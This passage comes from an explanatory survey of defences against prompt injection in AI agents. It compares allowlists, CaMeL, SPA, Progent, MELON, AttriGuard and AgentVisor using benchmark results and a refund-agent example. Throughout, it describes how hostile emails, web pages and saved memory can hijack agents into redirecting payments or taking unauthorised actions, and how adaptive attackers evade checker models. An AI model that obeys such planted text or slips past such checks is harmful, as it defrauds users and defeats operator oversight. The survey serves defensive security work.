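Defenders can fairly object that these tests gave attackers unusual advantages. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their search against detectors also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, whereas someone who emails the refund agent learns only whether the money arrives.

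David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so an operator who logs failed tool calls may notice an attack early. If an attacker needed 200 emails to get one refund, the shop could detect the attack from any of the 199 failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are worth having against unskilled or opportunistic attackers, but they found that combining several did not stop their attacks.

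However, an attacker may be able to practise without alerting the shop, because several of these detectors are free to download and anyone can test emails against a private copy. An attacking model trained on one kind of task can also succeed on others. Yin and colleagues trained one with only 4 billion parameters on 100 examples of a single kind of task. It then succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 sets of tasks, 12 of which were new to it. Fixed attacks had succeeded in at most 7%.

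Attacks on agents were harder. On AgentDojo, the attacking model succeeded in 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model trained to resist injection, compared with 2% or less for fixed attacks. More varied training raised the attacking model's success rate to 52%. The effort needed to find an attack protects the shop from casual fraudsters, but one skilled group could find an attack and share it with others.

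### Training on larger collections of attacks

Developers often attack their own models with automated tools, collect the injections that work and train the models to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more working attacks provides better training material. They ran two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 training tasks.

PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks against Qwen3-4B and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The team used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

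The team repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the models copied correct examples. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but this is limited evidence of a general pattern. There were only 40 tasks. In the first comparison, 19 were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one, and the other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks.

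Despite this finding, both trained copies of Qwen3-4B probably resisted attacks better than the untrained original. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model.

He and colleagues think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few techniques. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording or by how unpredictable the text is. When the team sorted the attacks by technique, both collections soon stopped getting better at explaining attacks from elsewhere. A language model assigned the scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgements.

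*AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier tools for attacking agents aim for a high success rate and do not report how many techniques they cover. Google's process for testing Gemini 4 does reward new techniques, but Google has not published figures on coverage. A vendor's statement that its agent trained on thousands of successful attacks is therefore hard to interpret.

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built in response, gives its attacking model an extra reward for techniques it has not used before. It collected even more injections than PISmith (8,299 against Qwen3-4B), yet agents trained on them had the lowest hijacking rate in all four settings, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. PIPETTE also trains the agent to look for instructions in each tool result and to check that its next action serves the user's task. The full training raised Qwen3-4B's success on ordinary tasks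 from 62% to 65%.

The team tested the full system against two programs that revised their attacks over about 250 attempts per task. The table shows the results of the more successful program for each model, along with earlier results for Meta-SecAlign.

| Defence | Tested by | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| Meta-SecAlign, 8B model, text tasks | Yin and colleagues | 7% | 87% |
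| Meta-SecAlign, Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE, Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| SecOPD, another training method, Qwen3.6-27B | He and colleagues | 0.5% | 30% |
| PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B | He and colleagues | 0.5% | 5% |
| PIPETTE, GPT-OSS-20B | He and colleagues | 2.2% | 10% |

The Qwen3.6-27B results are the best evidence for PIPETTE, because the same program hijacked the undefended model in 70% of tasks and PIPETTE reduced this to 5%. The Llama results are weaker evidence, because the program succeeded against the undefended Llama model in only 17.5% of tasks. That model completes just 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, so it may often have failed at the attacker's task because it wasn't capable enough.

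Meta-SecAlign's rates of 12.5% and 96% also suggest that PIPETTE was tested against a weaker attacker than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although the models and tasks differed. The programs attacking PIPETTE used a model with only 4 billion parameters and had no information about how the defence works, so they adapted only to the agent's responses. Knowledge of the defence raised the attack success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%. An attacker who designed text to get past PIPETTE's two checks might likewise succeed more than 10% of the time, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget could also raise the rate.

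## Allowlists and limits on what the agent may do

An allowlist is a fixed list of the sources, tools, destinations or values that the operator permits. An ordinary program compares each tool call with the list and blocks anything not on it, so the attacker's wording doesn't affect the check. Even an attack that gets past every filter faces this check, because it has to produce a tool call before it can move money or data.

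Allowlists apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining what it may do there. If the shop's payment system accepts the refund agent's key for any refund, the shop has to decide separately which refunds the agent may make. David C recommends reducing the impact of an attack, which such limits do.

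### What each list can stop

| What the list covers | Example for the refund agent | Where the shop enforces it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The order database, the returns policy and the courier's website | In the code that fetches text, before the text enters the context window | Hostile text on a listed source |
| Tools | Order lookup and refunds | In the application, when it offers tools to the model and again when it receives a call | Misuse of a listed tool |
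| Destinations | The card that paid for the order | In the refund tool or the payment system | An undeserved refund to that card |
| Argument values | Amounts up to the order's total | In the application, after the model writes the call and before it pays | A wrong amount below the total |

With only two tools on the allowlist, a hostile email cannot make the agent delete orders or forward the customer database. But suppose the refund tool lets the agent choose which account receives the money, because some customers' cards have expired. A hostile email could then redirect a genuine 40-euro refund to the attacker's account. The refund would pass the checks on tools and amounts, since the tool is on the allowlist and the amount is correct.

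A destination list that permits only the original card would block this theft. It would also block refunds to honest customers whose cards have expired, so staff would have to handle those. An attacker who has bought a lamp could still try to get a refund to the original card without returning the lamp.

A website on the source list may contain text written by many people. The courier's site might show delivery notes typed by customers, and a supplier's product page might show reviews. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that redirected agents through trusted platforms such as Reddit. An operator who allows Reddit lets in text from anyone with a Reddit account. The refund agent also has to read emails from strangers, and no source list can make those emails trustworthy.

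The shop has to enforce these lists in code, because the model may not follow them if they are only written in the system prompt, as Dong and colleagues' test of written rules showed. It also helps to keep the lists outside the prompt registry, so that if someone poisons the stored prompt to raise the refund limit, the application's code still enforces the original limit.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

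A fixed tool list is the same for every email, so it has to include the refund tool even when a customer only asks where a parcel is. In a stronger design, the system works out which calls a task needs before the agent reads any external content.

Willison proposed an early version, the dual LLM pattern, in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this pattern. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. A hostile line in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the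 attacker.

The researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, keeps the two models and adds checks on the data that passes between steps. In the refund agent, the shop's instructions would be trusted and the customer's email would not:

1. The planning model receives the shop's instructions and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the order number from the email, looks up the order and, if the warehouse has recorded a return, refunds the amount due.
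2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out code step by step, runs this plan. It gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format, in this case an order number.
3. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and with who may read it. These labels are called capabilities. The interpreter also records which later values depend on that answer.
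4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, this is a Python function that receives the call, its values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.
5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter makes it. Otherwise it blocks the call, or the application asks a person to approve it.

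An instruction in the email to refund a second order cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives the email. The email can still make the reading model return the wrong order number, perhaps one that belongs to another customer. To catch this, the shop needs a policy that checks that the order belongs to the sender. CaMeL's design therefore protects the sequence of steps, but how well it protects the values in each step depends on how good the policies are.

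CaMeL also trusts the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions. If someone has poisoned the registry prompt or changed a tool description, the hostile text goes straight to the planning model and can shape the plan. The policies would still apply unless the attacker could change them too.

### CaMeL's security and task completion

The DeepMind researchers said CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, according to Willison, though they also wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, but cites a different paper for this figure.

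*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower task completion rate for an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. The agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), though none of 629 attacks succeeded. SecureClaw is a competing defence that completed 59 of the same tasks, and its developers may not have achieved CaMeL's best performance. The two completion rates reported for CaMeL differ too much for an operator to rely on either without testing its own agent.

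In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives tasks to others. They used no policies, so their results measure only the effect of fixing the plan. For each model and setting, they ran 949 attacks on an extended version of AgentDojo. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
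|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent used CaMeL separately, every successful attack crossed from one agent to another. For example, one agent read a hostile web page and put part of it into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and based its plan on it. The extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends outside text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read.

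On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Few or no attacks succeeded against these two models even without CaMeL, so an operator who accepts the lower completion rate mainly gains protection against attacks the benchmark did not contain.

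That protection may be worth having, because Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's 0% may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences with adaptive attacks, and CaMeL and another system, ROPE, resisted them best. Both limit where each value in a tool call may come from, so an attacker gains little by rewording the attack.

### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle

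Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. For example, if an order record shows that the customer paid half by gift card, an ordinary agent can look up the card, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model anticipated this and wrote a branch for it. Some agents in the maintenance tests also continued with the wrong data. When a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates, it returned data for nearby ones, and the plan had no step to check the dates.

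Plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen need many more branches, since a pop-up or an unexpected page can appear at any step. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for such agents by having the planning model write fallbacks for what might appear. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The best models kept up to 57% of their normal performance.

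Attackers could still influence which branch of its plan the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. A policy on tool calls would be hard to write here, because a click at a given point on the screen can do almost anything.

For some tasks, outside text determines the steps the agent must take. If a manager tells an agent to do whatever a supplier's email asks, the planning model cannot list the steps without reading the email. The company then has to let the email influence the plan or have a person read it first.

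### SPA: labels that last from one request to the next

A fixed plan protects one request, but an agent with memory may reuse what it read earlier. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains a hostile instruction and the attacker's account number. If the agent adds the saved invoice to the planning model's context on Tuesday, the instruction can change the plan. Even if the plan doesn't change, the account number can end up in the payment.

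The SPA system makes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The planning model receives a description of each saved result, such as "invoice details", but not its contents. SPA restores the contents, with their original labels, only when the plan runs. MemLineage also records the origin of data in memory, but SPA uses the labels to check the whole plan in advance.

This is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and enforces rules on where each label may go. Each value has a confidentiality level $C$ and an integrity level $I$, which stands for how trustworthy it is. In the simple case where the levels are ranked, with higher $I$ meaning more trustworthy, a value $s$ may go to a destination $d$ only if

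$$C(s) \le C(d) \quad\text{and}\quad I(s) \ge I(d).$$

The condition on $C$ keeps secrets from recipients who aren't allowed to see them, and the condition on $I$ keeps untrusted data out of sensitive actions. A value computed from several others takes the highest $C$ and the lowest $I$ among them. A tool call inside an "if" statement also takes on the labels of the statement's condition, since that condition determines whether the call happens.

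In the refund agent, the order number comes from a stranger's email and has low integrity. The order record the agent looks up with that number, including the amount, inherits the low integrity. If the refund tool requires high integrity, SPA rejects every refund that a customer requests by email, including legitimate ones. The shop could lower the tool's requirement, but that would weaken the protection. It would be better to raise the order number's integrity after checking that the order belongs to the sender. Girrens and Wang leave such steps to future work.

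Their test results show how large a drawback this strictness is. They ran SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a modified version in which they split each task into several requests.

| Benchmark | Labels enforced | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | Yes | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests per task | No | 0.3% | 62.5% |
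| Several requests per task | Yes | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Planning first was enough to keep the attack success rate below 0.5%. On AgentDojo, enforcing the labels as well stopped the four attacks out of 949 that had still succeeded, but it almost halved the number of tasks completed. The 0.2% in the last row is probably a scoring error, because it comes from two runs in which SPA rejected the plan before it could run.

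The test provides less evidence about memory. When Girrens and Wang let the planning model read the saved contents without enforcing labels, the attack success rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%. They acknowledge that the attacks were therefore a poor test of whether SPA blocks delayed attacks through memory, as it is meant to.

SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planning model, which would help against a supplier who changes a description after approval. The model plans with imagined tools, and SPA then looks for real ones that match. It often found no match, and the agent completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks without labels and 6.7% with them.

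### Progent: permissions that can change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop but checks each tool call against a set of rules before it runs. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments. For example, a rule might let the agent refund only order 1234, and at most 40 euros. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads outside text, and may propose changes as the task goes on. An SMT solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that a set of rules $P$ allows, Progent applies new rules $P'$ automatically only when

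$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any change that widens the agent's permissions needs approval. Hostile text may fool the model that proposes the rules, but it cannot give the agent new permissions unless the approver accepts them. Proposing and approving rules this way also lets the agent take on work that a fixed plan cannot, such as completing a to-do list in an email.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user, so the low rates come mostly from well-chosen rules. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

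In the *SecureClaw* comparison, at least 20 of 629 attacks (about 3%) got past Progent. The agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks with Progent, twice as many as with CaMeL. An operator that needs most of its tasks completed might reasonably prefer Progent and accept that a few attacks will succeed.

Progent does not stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls, such as hostile text on a product page that leads a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. It also does not check the agent's written answers, so a document could still slant the agent's summary of complaints about a supplier. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, which are hard to write by hand.

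### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

Every tool in CaMeL needs a policy, and a large company may have hundreds of tools. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, warn that this will lead to duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. They recommend a set of simple rules that several tools can share.

Some requirements are hard to express as a check on a single call. For example, the shop might require the agent to notify the accounts department after every refund. CaMeL checks each call against its policies when the agent makes it, so the policies cannot easily require a later action. Checking calls one at a time may also reveal a violation only at the last step of a long task, after the shop has paid for the earlier steps. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before it runs and send any violation back to the planning model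 to repair. Their method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

People also have to approve rule changes that widen the agent's permissions. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the changes Progent proposed would have needed this approval, which Shi, He and colleagues consider a low burden. But at that rate, if the shop received 2,000 emails a day and each led to one proposed change, staff would have 120 requests to review every day. Willison notes that even careful people can end up saying yes to everything, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

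Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk so that the agent asks for approval less often. The agent could read open data after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and need strong approval for payments or outside messages. The shop's agent, for example, might look up orders automatically and need staff approval only for refunds to a new card. Tallam and Miller have not tested the scheme with CaMeL, so its effect on task completion is a prediction.

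*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, because its planning model writes a program, whereas an ordinary agent just picks a tool.

### Meta's Rule of Two

An operator without the time to write detailed policies may want a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one, intended to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

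- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* says that an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with human approval. The refund agent has all three because it reads strangers' emails, searches customers' orders and pays out money. Under the rule, the shop would have to supervise it or remove one of the properties. For example, the agent could draft refunds for staff to pay instead of moving money itself.

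Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) explains that the rule draws on a similar one from the Google Chrome team and on his own "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. But Willison later objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can together do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public web pages and posts to the shop's social media account satisfies the rule, yet a hostile page could make it post false claims about a recall. Willison adds that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

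The words "within a session" leave another gap. Suppose an agent saves a note about a hostile email, then uses it in a later session that has access to payments but receives no new email. Each session might appear to have only two of the properties. To apply the rule properly, the shop would have to treat saved text that came from outside as untrustworthy input every time the agent retrieves it.

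The rule is still a useful first check, because an operator can apply it in a few minutes and it identifies the agents that need closer attention. It doesn't account for how much harm an action can do, so it treats an agent that can refund five euros the same as one that can empty an account.

### Faults in the program that enforces the limits

Allowlists, policies and labels all depend on software, which can have bugs. CaMeL's interpreter can miss that a value depends on untrusted data. For example, a plan might set a refund to "approved" and change it to "refused" only if an untrusted email fails a test. If the email passes, the interpreter skips the change, so "approved" may keep its trusted label even though the outcome depended on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who credit this finding to Garby and colleagues, say multi-CaMeL has the same weakness.

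Information can also leak in ways that labels do not cover. Tallam and Miller describe a plan that reads a secret number and sends a harmless request that many times. The plan never sends the number itself, but anyone who can read the access log can learn it by counting the requests.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in the source code of agents that people install on their own computers. These agents can often run commands, open files and use saved passwords with the user's full privileges. The team collected 446 published security advisories for one such agent, OpenClaw. They describe how a program might load a skill and run its setup code before checking permission, or how a file path could lead outside the area the agent is supposed to stay in. Either fault would make the limit fail even if the model behaved perfectly.

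The team wrote search rules based on 229 of the advisories and tested the rules on the 217 published later. With one code-analysis tool, CodeQL, their rules found 75.1% of the later flaws, compared with 13.8% for the tool's standard security rules. But on current code, the rules raised so many alarms that sorting them took people substantial work. The advisories come from a single project, so they do not show how common such faults are in other agents.

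The shop can test its enforcement of these limits without a language model. It can send its application a call to an unlisted tool, a refund above the order's total and a refund to an unknown card, then check the payment system's records to make sure no money moved.

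## Checking whether an action fits the task

Semantic validation is meant to catch tool calls that stay within fixed limits but don't fit the task. Before the application runs a call, a checker, usually a second model, receives the authorised task, the proposed call and some context, and judges whether the call fits the task. For example, a 40-euro cap on refunds would still allow a smaller refund when the customer only wanted to know where a parcel was.

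Task Shield, an early example, compares each proposed call with the user's task and blocks calls that do not contribute to it, according to *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also favours checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task, rather than screening text before the model reads it, because the attacker can change the wording at will. But it criticises Task Shield for relying on the model's ordinary obedience to instructions, with no separate step that checks the action. The two papers' descriptions of Task Shield conflict, perhaps because they concern different implementations.

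### AgentVisor: a second model audits each call

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, treat the agent as untrusted and place a second model, the visor, between it and its tools. The visor receives the system instruction, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier calls and results. It does not receive the raw emails or web pages. It makes three checks in order:

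1. For "suitability", it decides whether the system instruction permits this assistant to use this tool.
2. For "taint", it decides whether the call serves the user's request or a reasonable step towards it.
3. For "integrity", it compares the values in the call, such as a recipient, with what the user specified or earlier steps established.

If a check fails, the visor reports which rule the call broke, and the agent writes one revised call. The application runs this revision without a second audit, so nothing would catch a bad one. In the formal description, the agent writes the revision from the structured history instead of the raw outside text, which lowers the risk.

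Ying and colleagues tested seven attack styles on 629 indirect cases from AgentDojo and 4,900 direct cases from another benchmark. GPT-4o ran the agent and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the visor. No direct attacks succeeded, whereas 83–97% did without a defence. The success rate of the strongest indirect attack fell from 45.1% to 0.7%. They report an overall attack success rate of 0.65%, although indirect attacks succeeded 1.73% of the time in a separate test of the same design.

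The agent completed 85% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with or without AgentVisor. On the direct benchmark, AgentVisor lowered completion from 94.25% to 91.35%. Ying and colleagues report an average loss of 1.45 points across the two benchmarks. With AgentVisor, tasks took about 1.4 times as long in normal use and 1.7 to 2.3 times as long under attack.

During indirect attacks, the agent completed 67% of users' tasks when the correction step let it revise bad calls, but only 13% when the visor just blocked them.

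The team's adaptive test used hostile text that addressed the defence itself, and no attack succeeded. The test was fairly easy to pass because the visor never reads the raw text. The study also did not include attacks that a program optimises over many attempts, which have broken many other defences.

### MELON: running the agent without the user's request

A successful injection makes the agent's next action depend mainly on outside text and hardly at all on the user's request. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) uses this to detect attacks by running the agent twice, once normally and once in a masked run that replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the tool results and follow any instructions in them. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the outside text alone was enough to cause it, and MELON stops the agent before the call runs.

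Suppose a manager asks the refund agent to summarise recent complaints, and one complaint contains a hostile instruction to issue a refund. Both runs produce the refund call, so MELON blocks it. If the manager had asked for a refund on a specific order, only the normal run would produce the call.

To compare calls, MELON turns each one into a short description and then into a list of numbers, $\phi$, that represents its meaning. Let $C$ be the calls in the normal run's current step and $H$ all calls so far from the masked run. MELON raises an alarm if

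$$\max_{c \in C,\; h \in H} \frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8.$$

It keeps the masked run's earlier calls because that run has no user task to finish first and may reach the attacker's task sooner.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON against four attack styles on AgentDojo's 629 cases. With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80% to 68%. Two other teams measured a smaller drop in task completion, of about 3 percentage points. MELON's second run roughly doubles the number of model calls, though it can run in parallel with the first.

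MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside source contained, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not errors. Their argument is reasonable, but MELON would still stop the agent from completing a to-do list that the user had written.

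The team also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted to change the agent's written answer, which MELON does not check. Most of the rest succeeded because the two runs used different calls to reach the same goal.

Zhu and colleagues describe MELON as provable, but the proof covers a version that averages the results of $n$ masked runs with different neutral requests. If $\mu$ is the expected similarity score for an attack and $\theta$ is a lower alarm threshold, the probability of missing the attack is at most

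$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 runs, the bound is about 0.03%. It assumes that the runs make independent errors, but the same model reads the same hostile text each time, so text that avoids detection in one masked run will probably avoid it in many others.

Adaptive attackers defeated the ordinary version. Nasr and colleagues reported success rates of 76% and 95% for their automated attacks and also collected 69 successful injections from human participants.

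### AttriGuard: running the agent with weakened outside text

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, also compare two runs, but they keep the user's request and change the outside text. If a call disappears when the text has less power to give orders, AttriGuard attributes the call to the text and blocks it. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call in the normal way.
2. Another model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports that the text contains a command. A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary.
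3. The agent chooses its next call again, with the same record of earlier actions but the rewritten results.
4. If the new run includes the same call with the same values, the application runs the original. If the new run doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If only the values differ, a judge model decides whether the call fits the user's task.

The quantity that AttriGuard tries to estimate is the effect of the outside text on a call $c$:

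$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the call with the original text and $p_0(c)$ its probability if the text could supply facts but not directions. Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities for whole calls, so AttriGuard checks whether the call survives one rerun.

On 882 AgentDojo attack cases covering four attack styles, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 16.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero with Llama 3.3. Ordinary task completion rose from 58% to 67% with Gemini and fell from 60% to 54% with Llama. The typical loss is about 3%, according to He, Zhu and colleagues. Under attack, tasks took almost three times as long as they did without a defence, and the Llama agent used about twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

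He, Zhu and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 82% against MELON with Gemini. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase its success rate against AttriGuard with Gemini, but raised its rate against MELON to 90%. AttriGuard used its stricter setting here. In another test, agents completed 3 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks with that setting than with the standard one.

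All the successful attacks on AttriGuard tried to make the agent visit a particular website. Looking up more information is a plausible part of many tasks, so it took little to prompt the visit, and the agent made the same call in the rerun. He, Zhu and colleagues argue that the method attributed these calls correctly and that the attacker's goal happened to overlap with the user's task. That explains the failures, but attackers can deliberately choose goals that overlap.

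The table compares the three systems on the same style of attack, a message presented as important. The figures come from each system's own developers, except for MELON's adaptive result.

| | AgentVisor | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Attack success, undefended | 45.1% | 51.0% | 33.0% |
| Attack success, defended | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
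| Ordinary tasks completed, undefended | 85% | 80% | 58% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, defended | 85% | 68% | 67% |
| Extra cost | 1.4 times the time in normal use, 1.7 times under indirect attack | About twice the model calls | About three times the time under attack |
| Adaptive attack success | 0%, in a limited test | 76–95% | 6.6% |

### What caused an action and who authorised it

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) question whether finding the cause of a tool call can show that the call is legitimate. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice, and the agent looks up her account number. The number has to influence the payment, but the user still chose Alice. A hostile document that replaces Alice with someone else also influences the payment.

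They built 24 pairs of authorised and unauthorised actions and ran each action through AttriGuard ten times. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge model blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of the unauthorised actions skipped the judge because they exactly matched a call in the rerun, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones.

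AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let the agent work through 14 whole tasks. With conflicting outside text, the unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. This is partly because the agent carries on after a block. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. In the nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the user never got the intended result.

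The team also found a fault in the version they tested that made the next group of tool calls skip the check after some blocks. The fault affected 18 of 168 sensitive calls, two of which produced the unauthorised result.

### Checkers that read the hostile text

A checker may need outside text to determine why the agent proposed a call, but reading it exposes the checker to the same attack. AgentVisor gives the visor only summaries of tool results, though a summary can still contain an attacker's false claim. AttriGuard's rewriting model reads all of the outside text. The automated attacker tried to give that model instructions and failed. He, Zhu and colleagues credit this to the model's short context and narrow task.

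Another defence, DRIFT, includes a model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. In *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are still low, but DRIFT also cut ordinary task completion with GPT-4o-mini by 18 percentage points.

Hostile text can also make a checker too strict. Ahad and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, which reasons about the text that most influenced a call. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions, including the authorised ones. An attacker who cannot get a refund from the shop's agent might still be able to block other customers' refunds.

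### Vague requests

A checker can compare a tool call with a specific request, such as refunding 40 euros on order 1234. If a manager asks the agent to deal with everything in the inbox, almost any action could fit.

*AutoDojo* grouped user tasks by how much they left open. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside content decide the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two more specific groups. DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% in every group, partly because it often allowed only tools that read data when the request was vague. This restriction is safe, but it prevents the agent from doing much of what the user wanted.

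MELON tends to treat complete delegation as an attack, while He, Zhu and colleagues placed it outside AttriGuard's scope and removed such cases from their benchmark. AttriGuard's 0% result therefore does not cover cases where a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

### Harmful values in legitimate tasks

An attacker may leave the task unchanged and alter only a fact the agent relies on. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tested text meant to make a model mistake an attacker's data for trusted details, such as the sender of an email. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while these false details succeeded in 49.1% of 108 cases.

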